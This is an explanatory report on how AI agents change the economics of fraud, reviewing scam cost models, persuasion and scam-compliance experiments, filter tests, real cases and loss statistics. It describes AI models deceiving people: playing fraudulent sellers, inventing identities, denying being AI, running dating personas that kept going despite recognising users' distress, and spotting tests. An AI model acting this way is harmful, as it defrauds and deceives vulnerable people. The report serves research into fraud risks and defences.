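Scammers find it harder to choose whom to pursue when fewer people would pay. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't can tell which is which 90% of the time, and a successful scam earns nine times what a failed one costs. The most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the people who would pay if they are one in ten of the population, but only 34% if they are one in a hundred, because pursuing the rest would mean too many conversations with people who wouldn't pay.

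Cheaper conversation has the opposite effect. Suppose the furniture scammer has the same 90% skill and faces a million people, of whom 1,000 would pay if approached. Herley's model implies that at $1.50 per conversation, the scammer should talk to about 2,000 people and will rob about 140. At 1.5 cents, the scammer should talk to about 370,000 and will rob about 930, which raises profit from roughly $2,800 to $33,500. The scammer should still skip the other 630,000 or so, who look too unlikely to pay to justify spending 1.5 cents on each.

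Real populations won't match the bell curves in the model, so the exact figures mean little. But a lower cost per target is enough on its own to increase the number of victims. The additional 790 victims are people who looked like poor prospects, perhaps because they seemed careful or had little money, and who were protected by the cost of human labour. A scammer who can afford to talk to them also has less reason to tell an absurd story, so these people would probably receive more plausible approaches than they do now.

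Low costs also make it easier to start scamming. By Herley's calculation, a scammer who has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding a victim. At 1.5 cents per attempt, the same money pays for more than 600,000 attempts. Herley also describes a catch-22 in which scammers need examples of past victims to learn whom to target, but can't afford to find those victims until they have learned. If one person in 10,000 would pay, finding a hundred payers at random takes about a million conversations. Those conversations would cost $1.5 million in human labour at the rate in the furniture example, or $15,000 in model time.

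One defence Herley proposed was to flood scammers with fake victims, so that they waste labour on useless conversations. This is much less effective against a scammer who uses AI agents, because each wasted conversation costs only a cent or two and the scammer can tolerate a great many. Fake victims can still be useful for collecting evidence.

For years, scammers have been able to reach huge numbers of people cheaply, as long as the scam needed no conversation. Herley gives spam as the case where sending costs almost nothing and the sender has little reason for restraint. More recently, Asia Times reported on fake road-toll messages that send people to a fraudulent website. One campaign allegedly sent 330,000 texts in a day, and some of the software kits behind such schemes probably cost less than $500. Agents make it similarly cheap to run scams in which the victim wants to ask questions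 first.

### Accounts become the larger cost

Squire's experiment covered only the conversation. She notes that a working scam also needs a real listing, an account that survives the platform's moderation, and a way to move the money.

Some of these things have known prices. Gressel and colleagues report that romance-baiting operations often buy the identities they use for social media and dating profiles, at $70 to $100 each. Suppose an identity costs $85 and the platform bans the account after 100 conversations. That adds 85 cents to the cost of each conversation, more than fifty times what the model costs. In the furniture example, a scammer using a model now needs 2.1% of targets to pay, compared with 5.6% for a scammer using human labour and the same accounts, so the model's advantage falls from a hundredfold to less than threefold.

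If the account lasts for 1,000 conversations, the model's break-even point drops to about 0.24% and its advantage returns to around sixteenfold. The account lifetimes are invented, but they show that the advantage depends heavily on how quickly platforms find and close scam accounts. Bans could easily be the main expense for a scammer using a model, whereas a scammer employing people also had a large wage bill.

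Agents are also getting more ways to use accounts. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, catalogued 177,436 public tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Tools that act, for instance by sending an email, clicking through a website or making a phone call, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rest only read or analyse information. The number of tool packages, called servers, that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

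Stein's data are good evidence that an agent can now operate most of the channels a scam uses, but weak evidence about whether criminals use agents this way. Downloads don't show whether anyone used a tool or what for, and about 90% of them are of software development tools. The data also leave out private tools, which criminals might prefer. A payment tool only lets an agent move money through an account that somebody has already opened, and the bank or exchange can still freeze that account.

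### Cash-out

Older research on online crime gives a strong reason to doubt that cheap conversation will lead to much more fraud. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) examines how criminals empty bank accounts using stolen passwords. Banks can reverse an ordinary transfer once the customer complains, so the criminals need mules. In the paper's example, the criminal sends $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and wires $90 abroad in an irreversible transfer. The bank later refunds the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule, who ends up $90 poorer.

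Stolen passwords sold for only about 5% of the money in the accounts. Florêncio and Herley concluded that criminals had too few money mules to empty all the accounts they had passwords for, and that a small fall in password theft therefore wouldn't reduce fraud at all. By the same logic, if scammers already have more willing victims than they can collect money from, a cheaper way to find victims won't earn them any more.

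But in a scam, unlike a password theft, the victim makes the payment, which banks call an authorized push payment. The US rule behind Florêncio and Herley's argument protects customers against transfers they didn't authorize. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), fast payment systems and rapid laundering limit how much of the money from authorized push payments anyone recovers. A scammer therefore has less need for a mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one, but still needs a way to receive the money without leading police to them.

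Criminals can also buy laundering services. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, according to estimates by the analytics firm Chainalysis reported in The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), citing the same research, reports that the networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years. These totals include the proceeds of many crimes besides scams, but they suggest that laundering capacity can expand to meet demand and so limits scams less than the supply of money mules seemed to in 2010.

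Shutting down a marketplace doesn't necessarily reduce capacity for long either. When Huione Guarantee, a large market for laundering services, announced its closure, it encouraged its merchants to move to another, Tudou Guarantee. According to RUSI, a British security think tank, Tudou handled a further $14.6 billion in transactions before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. But the business still depends on people. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, describes brokers who typically rent bank accounts and wallets from individuals, and cheaper models don't lower what the brokers pay for them.

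Higher laundering fees alone probably wouldn't restore the old filter. Even if launderers took 90% of each $70 payment, the scammer using a model would break even with 0.2% of targets paying. A shortage of accounts would matter more. The furniture scammer who robs 930 people instead of 140 has nearly seven times as many payments to receive, and each one is another chance for a victim to report the account. If an account can take only so many payments before the bank closes it, the scammer earns most by using it for large ones. In that case criminals might use cheap conversation to search for richer victims instead of committing the many small thefts that the break-even formula permits.

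### Would groups that use forced labour switch?

Many romance-baiting operations rely on trafficked people whom they hold in compounds and threaten with violence. Gressel and colleagues argue that such groups have reason to automate because models could cost less than workers, hold many more conversations in many languages, leave no compound for police to raid, and perhaps win more trust. But insiders they interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to models.

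That judgement may already be out of date. Squire's figure comes from late 2026, and *Chatterbox* held long conversations for a couple of dollars a day. But even with low model prices, a group that already has a compound saves little more than a worker's food and lodging by replacing that worker, because it still has to pay for the building and for protection from local authorities. The compounds also overcharge workers for amenities to keep them in debt, which recovers some of the expense. A group gains much more from automation if it can close the building, and police pressure could push it to do so.

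People will likely keep handling the final stage for longer than the earlier ones. Insiders consistently said that senior staff take over when it is time to get a victim to invest. The cost of the conversation hardly matters at this stage. If a victim might hand over $50,000 and the group keeps 60%, a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of payment costs the group $300 on average, which would pay for a lot of skilled labour. Groups will probably automate this work only when they trust a model to do it at least as well as their best people.

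The limited evidence on current practice fits a gradual change. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, August 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a Cambodian network whose members used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, invent investment experts and pose as police. People still operated these scams, so they were AI-assisted rather than agent-run. But OpenAI can only see groups that use its products, so groups that use open-weight models instead wouldn't appear in its reports.

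Newcomers to scamming may have the strongest reason to use agents, because they have no compound or existing workforce to keep busy. Staff were also the one thing a small group couldn't easily buy. An insider told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200, and identities and money laundering are for sale too.

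## What do experiments show about AI models running scams?

Experiments suggest that AI models can win people's trust in conversation at least as well as briefly trained staff can, and that most current models will play the scammer in a simple scam when asked. But nobody has tested the models on unwitting people who could lose real money. Some of the studies test capability, one tests propensity, and one tests how much a model helps a person run a scam.

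### A week of conversation with real people

Gressel and colleagues ran the closest test so far of an agent in a romance-baiting role. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and told each one to expect two chat partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Both partners worked from a plan based on scammers' own manuals, but kept to friendship and never asked for money. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

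Only 22 people completed the trial, so these percentages represent about ten people and four people. The volunteers also rated their trust in each partner on standard questionnaires, and the agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007, a gap that chance would rarely produce). It did best on emotional trust, while its lead on reliability was small enough that it could be due to chance. Volunteers sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

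The trial is weaker evidence about how an agent compares with a professional scammer. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that workers in scam compounds have months of practice and a desperate motive to succeed, so real scammers would probably do better than 18%. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app.

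The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets ignore a stranger's first message. Installing an app also costs nothing, so the researchers warn against reading 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money.

The trial is better evidence that an agent can keep up a false identity for a week. Some volunteers briefly suspected a machine, but nearly all of them later decided they were talking to a person, and volunteers accepted ordinary excuses when the agent forgot a name. When told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It could also mean that people had noticed oddities but had no reason to act on them, in which case a warning beforehand might help real targets. Asking the agent directly whether it is an AI probably wouldn't help. In a separate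 test, three companies' models played the same kind of character while the researchers asked them five versions of the question "are you an AI?", 20 times each. None of the answers disclosed that the character was an AI.

The figure of 87% of staff working on contact and trust-building comes from a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped from insiders' accounts, so other operations may differ. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. The researchers heard of no group that had handed the whole trust-building stage to an agent, so the trial tested a step these groups had apparently not yet taken.

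### Professional persuaders and real donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against much stronger human competitors in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. For one experiment, they hired 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour, gave them a week's notice, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best. The canvassers and several AI models held text conversations with people who could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI models were more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money.

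The experiment used real money, and the human persuaders were skilled and had a reason to try. But the charity was genuine and well known, and nobody risked more than a £1 bonus. Persuading someone to put their savings into a stranger's investment scheme is probably much harder. Still, the experiment measures a capability that fundraisers and scammers share, and the researchers list scams among the uses that worry them.

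Their other experiments suggest that speed and length help explain the AI models' advantage. People rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI models averaged 294 words and answered almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared, though by then the debaters had also practised against the AI and studied their earlier conversations.

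A scammer posing as an ordinary person can't send 300 words in a second without arousing suspicion, so the advantage of writing quickly and at length might not carry over to fraud. Yet the agent in the WhatsApp trial aimed for messages of 10 to 30 words, often waited minutes before replying, and still did better than the humans it was compared with. Perhaps people change their political opinions because of facts, which an AI can supply in bulk, but grow attached to whoever pays them attention. Or perhaps university staff are easier to outperform than champion debaters. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these explanations. The answer may not matter much to a scammer, since an agent that only equalled a human worker would still usually cost far less.

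### Simulated fraud rings

In 2025, researchers in Shanghai used simulations to study whether several AI agents can commit fraud together. Shanghai AI Lab published the first results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), and Ren, Zheng and colleagues gave a fuller account in *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025). They built a small social network in which language models played 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters. The fraudsters could post, comment, send private messages and plan together, and their opening posts covered 28 types of fraud.

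More capable models were usually better at fraud. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models never got money in a private conversation, while DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 60% of its conversations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a capable model that succeeded in only 21%.

A fraud ring's success depended only partly on its agents' skill in private conversation. DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of all users, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its agents posted and commented more in public and supported each other's stories. When Ren and colleagues stopped the DeepSeek-R1 agents from coordinating in private, the share of users they defrauded fell to 17%.

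These models are now old, and the percentages depend heavily on which model plays the victims. DeepSeek-V3 got money in 46% of its private conversations when a mid-sized Qwen model played the users, in 10% when a larger Qwen model did, and in none when DeepSeek-V3 also played the users. We therefore can't use the success rates to estimate how often real people would pay. The trend across models is more informative, since every fraudster in the main comparison faced the same simulated victims. It suggests that more capable models would be better at fraud if they complied with requests to commit it.

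Shanghai AI Lab ran this simulation alongside tests for biological and cyber risks, so at least one developer has made fraud part of a frontier risk assessment. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for the other risks but not for fraud, explaining that a model's capability alone isn't enough to judge this kind of risk.

### Which models agree to run a scam

Squire provides the best evidence on whether models will go along with a known scam at all. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tests that measure how much money a model can persuade another party to hand over. In Squire's experiment, each of ten models available in late 2026 played the furniture seller in 120 conversations, 30 with each of four types of simulated buyer. She gave the models ordinary instructions and did not try to get around their safeguards. The buyer sent money in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or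 61%.

| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Seller refused or warned the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
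| Muse Spark | 58 | 1 | 6 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

(The table leaves out five conversations that settled nothing.)

Three of the four buyer types, ranging from trusting to fairly careful, paid in about 90% of the conversations in which the model played along. Even the careful buyer usually gave in once the seller offered to take half the fee up front. The fourth type, a guarded buyer who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, findable person, paid in only 21%. Sonnet, GPT and Opus nearly always agreed to let this buyer pay on delivery. Nemotron and Qwen mostly stuck to their terms and lost the sale. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented an identity. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. Asking who the seller is evidently gives little protection if the buyer accepts whatever name or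 number the seller provides.

In 472 conversations, the selling model treated the exchange as a possible scam in its private reasoning or messages. The buyer kept the money in 339 of them and lost it in the other 133. Sonnet accounted for 65 of those losses, Kimi for 29 and Opus for 25. Some models reasoned that they honestly meant to deliver the furniture, and others that this was only role-play. Squire concludes that they were judging their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk. The true number of such losses may be higher than 133, because she couldn't read GPT's reasoning.

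Many of the other payments have a more innocent explanation. Squire's instructions told the model to get the buyer to pay before delivery, but they didn't call this a scam or reveal that the furniture would never arrive. A model that didn't notice the fraud could have acted as if it were helping an honest, if pushy, seller. The 61% therefore combines willingness to defraud people with failure to notice fraud. A developer would want to distinguish the two because they have different remedies. But the victim loses the money either way, and a real scammer has no reason to tell the model the truth.

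The payment rates don't predict how people would behave, as Squire acknowledges. The same model played buyer and seller in each conversation, and the buyers had instructions to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. The seller also suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, most often when the seller was Opus or Kimi, so some models may have behaved slightly better than they would for a real criminal.

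### Why refusal rates misstate safety

In Squire's experiment, buyers lost money to GPT in 90 conversations, to Sonnet in 78 and to Opus in 25. Opus usually stayed in character but changed the deal so that the buyer paid nothing until the furniture arrived. A count of refusals misses this protection and makes the three models look almost identical, because they gave only seven refusals or warnings among them in 360 conversations.

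Warnings didn't always protect the buyer. Muse broke character to warn the buyer in 59 conversations, but in four of them it went straight back to selling, and three of those four buyers paid. Some simulated buyers dismissed honest warnings as prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), a mistake human buyers wouldn't make.

The Shanghai simulations give another reason to be cautious about relying on refusal rates. Nearly all the models rarely refused (Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time), yet several almost never managed to take anyone's money. A model that rarely refuses may be good at fraud, bad at it, or protecting the victim without saying so.

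Squire recommends scoring models by what happens to the other party's money. Her method seems practical, since a human coder who didn't know which model was in each conversation agreed with the automated outcome labels in 92 of 100 sampled conversations. But the score then depends on the simulated victim, so developers would need to use the same victim for every model. They would probably also need a more suspicious one as models improve, because Kimi already gets money from the guarded buyer in 63% of attempts.

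### Whether content filters notice

When a model doesn't refuse, software that screens its messages might still catch the scam. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for realism. None of the filters correctly detected any of the dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them and the others flagged 2% or less, but every flag was a false alarm, including one that classified an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment.

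Llama Guard did much better with cruder scams, flagging 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of online-shopping scams. The other two filters flagged none of either, which is unsurprising because OpenAI and Google designed them mainly to find abusive language. Trust-building is harder to detect because each message is unobjectionable on its own.

The test dialogues were synthetic and ended before the request for money, which is presumably the easiest part to spot. The researchers also didn't test systems that analyze whole conversations or account behavior. The results are a good reason not to rely on message-by-message filters for this kind of scam, but they don't show that a developer couldn't detect it by other means.

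### Help for people who run the scam themselves

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they tested how much 14 models would help a criminal with a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive, or identity theft. Each test was a series of 12 requests that followed the crime from planning to expansion. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped write the marking scheme.

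Another model then graded each answer from 1 to 6 on whether a criminal could use it directly, and again on whether it went beyond what experts thought a web search would provide. In 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of answers were refusals or too generic to use, and 67.5% were refusals or no better than basic search results.

Only 5.6% of answers contained material that was ready to use or better, but the share was 22.5% for two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed. One of these, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, is small by current standards, yet it produced the most usable answers of any model tested. Larger and newer models didn't consistently give more help. In this test, safeguards seem to have mattered more than general ability.

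A determined criminal could probably get more help from the guarded models than these figures suggest. Mai and colleagues made only basic attempts to bypass safeguards, but requests with an innocent-sounding purpose still got noticeably more help than openly criminal ones. They also tested only text, though much reported AI fraud uses images or video. They relied on experts to judge what a web search would provide, rather than comparing the models with people who actually searched, so the study gives only a rough measure of counterfactual uplift.

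### Why advice and execution give different answers

Models give criminals little usable advice yet will run a scam for them, which seems odd. Model age explains some of the difference, since Squire's models were about a year newer than most of those that Mai and colleagues tested. But it can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the advice study and also won over volunteers on WhatsApp and defrauded simulated users in Shanghai.

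A request for help avoiding detection tends to reveal its purpose, unlike a friendly message about someone's day. The advice study tests whether a model can supply a missing skill, as tests for biological weapons do, but romance-baiting groups mainly need labour. A model could do the work of most of an experienced gang's staff without teaching the gang anything.

The low scores that Mai and colleagues found are therefore decent evidence that models with safeguards don't train many new fraudsters, but weak evidence about whether existing groups could use AI to expand, or whether a newcomer could skip the training and have an agent talk to victims.

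More capable models can also be less willing to run a scam. In the Shanghai simulations, stronger models usually stole more, but in Squire's experiment, Opus took money less often than any model except Grok. This was mostly because Opus declined to press its advantage, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could run the scam. Its restraint also does little to limit fraud elsewhere, because a scammer can use an open-weight model such as Kimi or DeepSeek. A propensity test is most useful for judging one company's product, while the total amount of fraud depends more on the most compliant model that is capable enough to run the scam.

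### What nobody has measured

The experiments also differ in who was on the other side of the conversation and what they had to lose.

| Study | What it measures | Who the AI dealt with | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Capability | 22 volunteers, unaware that one partner was an AI | Installing a harmless app |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Capability | People who could donate to charity | Part of a £1 bonus |
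| Ren and colleagues | Capability, in groups | Simulated users | Simulated money |
| Squire | Propensity | Simulated buyers | A simulated fee of $35 or $70 |
| Mai and colleagues | Help to a human criminal | Nobody, as the requests followed a fixed script | Nothing |

None of these studies measured how often an agent takes real money from people who don't know they are being tested, mostly for ethical reasons. Estimates of an agent's profits therefore still depend on a guess about the chance of payment in the break-even formula. Gressel and colleagues used the app because they couldn't simulate real theft, and an experiment that defrauded strangers would be a crime in most places. Mai and colleagues cite a test by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. That test came closer to studying real victims, but it used emails, not long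 conversations run by an agent.

The missing number could be higher or lower than the experiments suggest. Real targets can ignore a stranger, ask a relative for advice or have a payment blocked by their bank, and they have far more reason to be careful with their savings than with an app. But scammers look for lonely, trusting people, while Gressel and colleagues recruited mostly university graduates, who they think were probably harder to fool than typical victims. Crime reports are of limited help in getting a better estimate because victims often can't tell whether they were talking to a person or an agent.

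## How much AI-run fraud is there, and could it reach a catastrophic scale?

Nobody has a good count of the fraud that AI agents commit. AI companies have documented several scams in which models talked to victims, including one in which the models probably did most of the talking, but none that ran without human operators. US complaint data link about 4% of internet crime losses to AI. Fraud losses are already so large that an AI-caused rise of a few per cent would add more than $1 billion a year, but they would have to rise far more to reach the level that OpenAI calls severe harm.

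### What models and people did in known cases

The best evidence about real operations comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Investigators can read the scammers' prompts, so they have a fairly good idea of what the model did. They mostly have to rely on the scammers' own claims about how much money the scams made.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation it calls Date Bait, which very likely worked from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. Social media ads for a fake dating agency led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent each man to Telegram. There, he received a mix of automated replies and messages from staff using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of paid tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Finally,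 the scammers invented fees to take whatever money he had left.

The Date Bait scam was partly automated, with a chatbot making the first contact and people taking over as the sums grew. The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI thinks the scam's targeted ads were an important source of victims, and that how a scam reaches people matters a great deal regardless of how much AI it uses.

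In False Witness, another operation that very likely came from Cambodia, scammers offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. They invented at least six law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from victims, but also to make fake bar association cards. The scammers promised to charge nothing until they had recovered the money, then demanded deposits or a 15% "service fee" in advance. People still ran the conversations, so this was AI-assisted fraud.

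Scam networks also continue to hire people for this work. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs, offering flights, meals and visas. It kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. The network would have had little reason to recruit more workers if agents could already replace them.

Other criminals sell AI tools to scammers. Anthropic (2025) found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that wrote romance-scam messages and advertised Claude as its model with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). Many of those users were presumably scammers, so the figure doesn't indicate how many victims there were. Anthropic also found someone using Claude to help run a service that sold synthetic identities. Scammers need these too, so AI may be making it easier to produce more than just their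 messages.

### The closest case to agent-run fraud

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a far more automated operation. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

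The personas had instructions never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The studio paid gig workers for the parts Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls and following users on social media. These workers chose each message from three suggestions written by another model. Users had an allowance of matches and messages and paid for more with in-app coins.

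This operation fits the definition of agent-run fraud because agents handled most of the profiles and probably most of the contact. It also goes further than the romance-baiting groups that Gressel and colleagues studied, none of which was known to have handed the whole trust-building stage to an agent. But the studio charged people to keep talking, whereas romance baiting aims to take their savings, and Anthropic gives no total for the losses. The case therefore shows that agents can deceive thousands of people at once, but is little evidence that they can complete a large theft.

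Claude's safeguards did little to stop the studio. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where users described serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but continued.

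### Impersonating executives and officials

The best-known high-value case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues deceived an employee in Hong Kong during a video meeting. The employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Police believed that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from existing footage, so this was AI-assisted fraud with no sign that an AI agent was involved.

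Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns that use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The callers build trust, then try to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money.

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Known scale | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating-app network, 2026 | Ran most of the profiles | Built the apps, made video calls | At least 25,000 people in two weeks, losses unknown | Agent-run, with human help |
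| Date Bait, 2026 | Received targets, wrote and translated messages | Pressed for larger payments | Thousands of dollars a day, unverified | Partly automated |
| False Witness, 2026 | Translated messages, forged documents | Ran the conversations | Thousands of dollars per victim, unverified | AI-assisted |
| Cambodian network with "chatter" jobs, 2026 | Wrote and translated messages, made fake documents | Ran several types of scam | Hundreds of targets, unverified | AI-assisted |
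| Telegram bot, 2025 | Suggested messages | Sent them to victims | More than 10,000 monthly users, victims unknown | AI-assisted |
| Arup, 2024 | Imitated faces and voices | Planned the fraud and collected the money | $25.6 million | AI-assisted |

None of these operations used AI agents for every step from first contact to cash-out. That is only weak evidence that no such operation exists, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't see what gangs do with open-weight models they run themselves. But Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or novel, so the typical scammer probably uses less automation than the dating-app studio did.

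### How much people lose to fraud

The IC3 received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Online fraud accounted for about 453,000 of the complaints and $17.7 billion of the losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The rest came from other internet crimes, such as data breaches.

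Investment fraud was the most expensive type in the IC3's breakdown, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to redirect company payments, was second at $3 billion. Romance scams cost $929 million, but romance baiting ends in a fake investment, so it is probably counted largely as investment fraud. Non-payment and non-delivery, the category closest to the furniture scam in Squire's experiment, cost $503 million. Scams that take small amounts seem to make up a fairly small share of reported losses.

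The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, separately received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion the year before. Investment scams again cost the most, at $7.9 billion, with an average of more than $10,000 per person. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's would count some victims twice.

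In the UK, payment fraud losses came to £1.17 billion in 2024, including £451 million in payments that victims authorized themselves, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The figures come from banks and other payment firms, so they depend less on victims filing complaints than the American totals do, but they also cover a narrower range of fraud.

All of these totals are too low. Lois Greisman, an FTC official, told reporters that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones because many victims never come forward (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). She also attributed some of the increase to a sharp rise in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

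Estimates of how much fraud goes unreported are guesswork. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, puts the true US cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The group's figures for cryptocurrency crime and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the reported ones, so it seems to have applied a single multiplier to everything. But reporting rates probably differ between victims of a $50,000 investment scam and victims of a $70 delivery scam, and between people defrauded by AI and people defrauded by a human.

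### The estimate for romance baiting

The most widely cited academic figure is that romance baiting took at least $75 billion between January 2020 and February 2024. John Griffin and Kevin Mei, finance researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, started with cryptocurrency addresses from more than 4,000 victims. They traced the money through public transaction records to accounts at large exchanges, where criminals could convert it. *More on Pig Butchering* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) quotes their finding that about 88% of the funds moved through addresses on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

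This method counts money from people who never complained to the police. But it measures the money that reached suspicious accounts, and Griffin told TIME that some of it could have come from other crimes. *Victim as a Service* cites the $75 billion as direct losses from romance baiting, which is a stronger claim than the method supports.

*How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, a later version of the research by Griffin and Mei, estimates that $27.8 billion a year entered suspicious accounts between 2021 and 2023, of which only $5.6 billion a year came from Western exchanges. The total is well above the roughly $18 billion a year implied by the earlier figure, although the two figures cover different periods.

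People ran most of this fraud without help from a capable chatbot, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. By then, romance baiting was already a business worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The amount of fraud AI has added can't be measured from total losses alone.

### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI published a separate figure for AI for the first time in its 2025 data. It received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Those losses were 4.3% of all reported internet crime losses and about 5% of online fraud losses.

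AI-linked complaints made up about 5% of online fraud complaints. Their average loss was about $39,900, almost the same as the $39,100 average for online fraud in general. These data show no sign that AI makes each successful fraud larger. AI could still make fraud more frequent, but one year of figures can't show a trend.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor. That is reasonable if it refers to how often criminals use AI, since victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written message. But the losses that AI caused could be lower, because many of these victims might have lost the same money to a human scammer. Some may also have mentioned AI because the fake investment claimed to use it. The figure covers every kind of AI involvement, from a cloned voice to a translated email, so nobody can use it to work out what share was run by AI agents.

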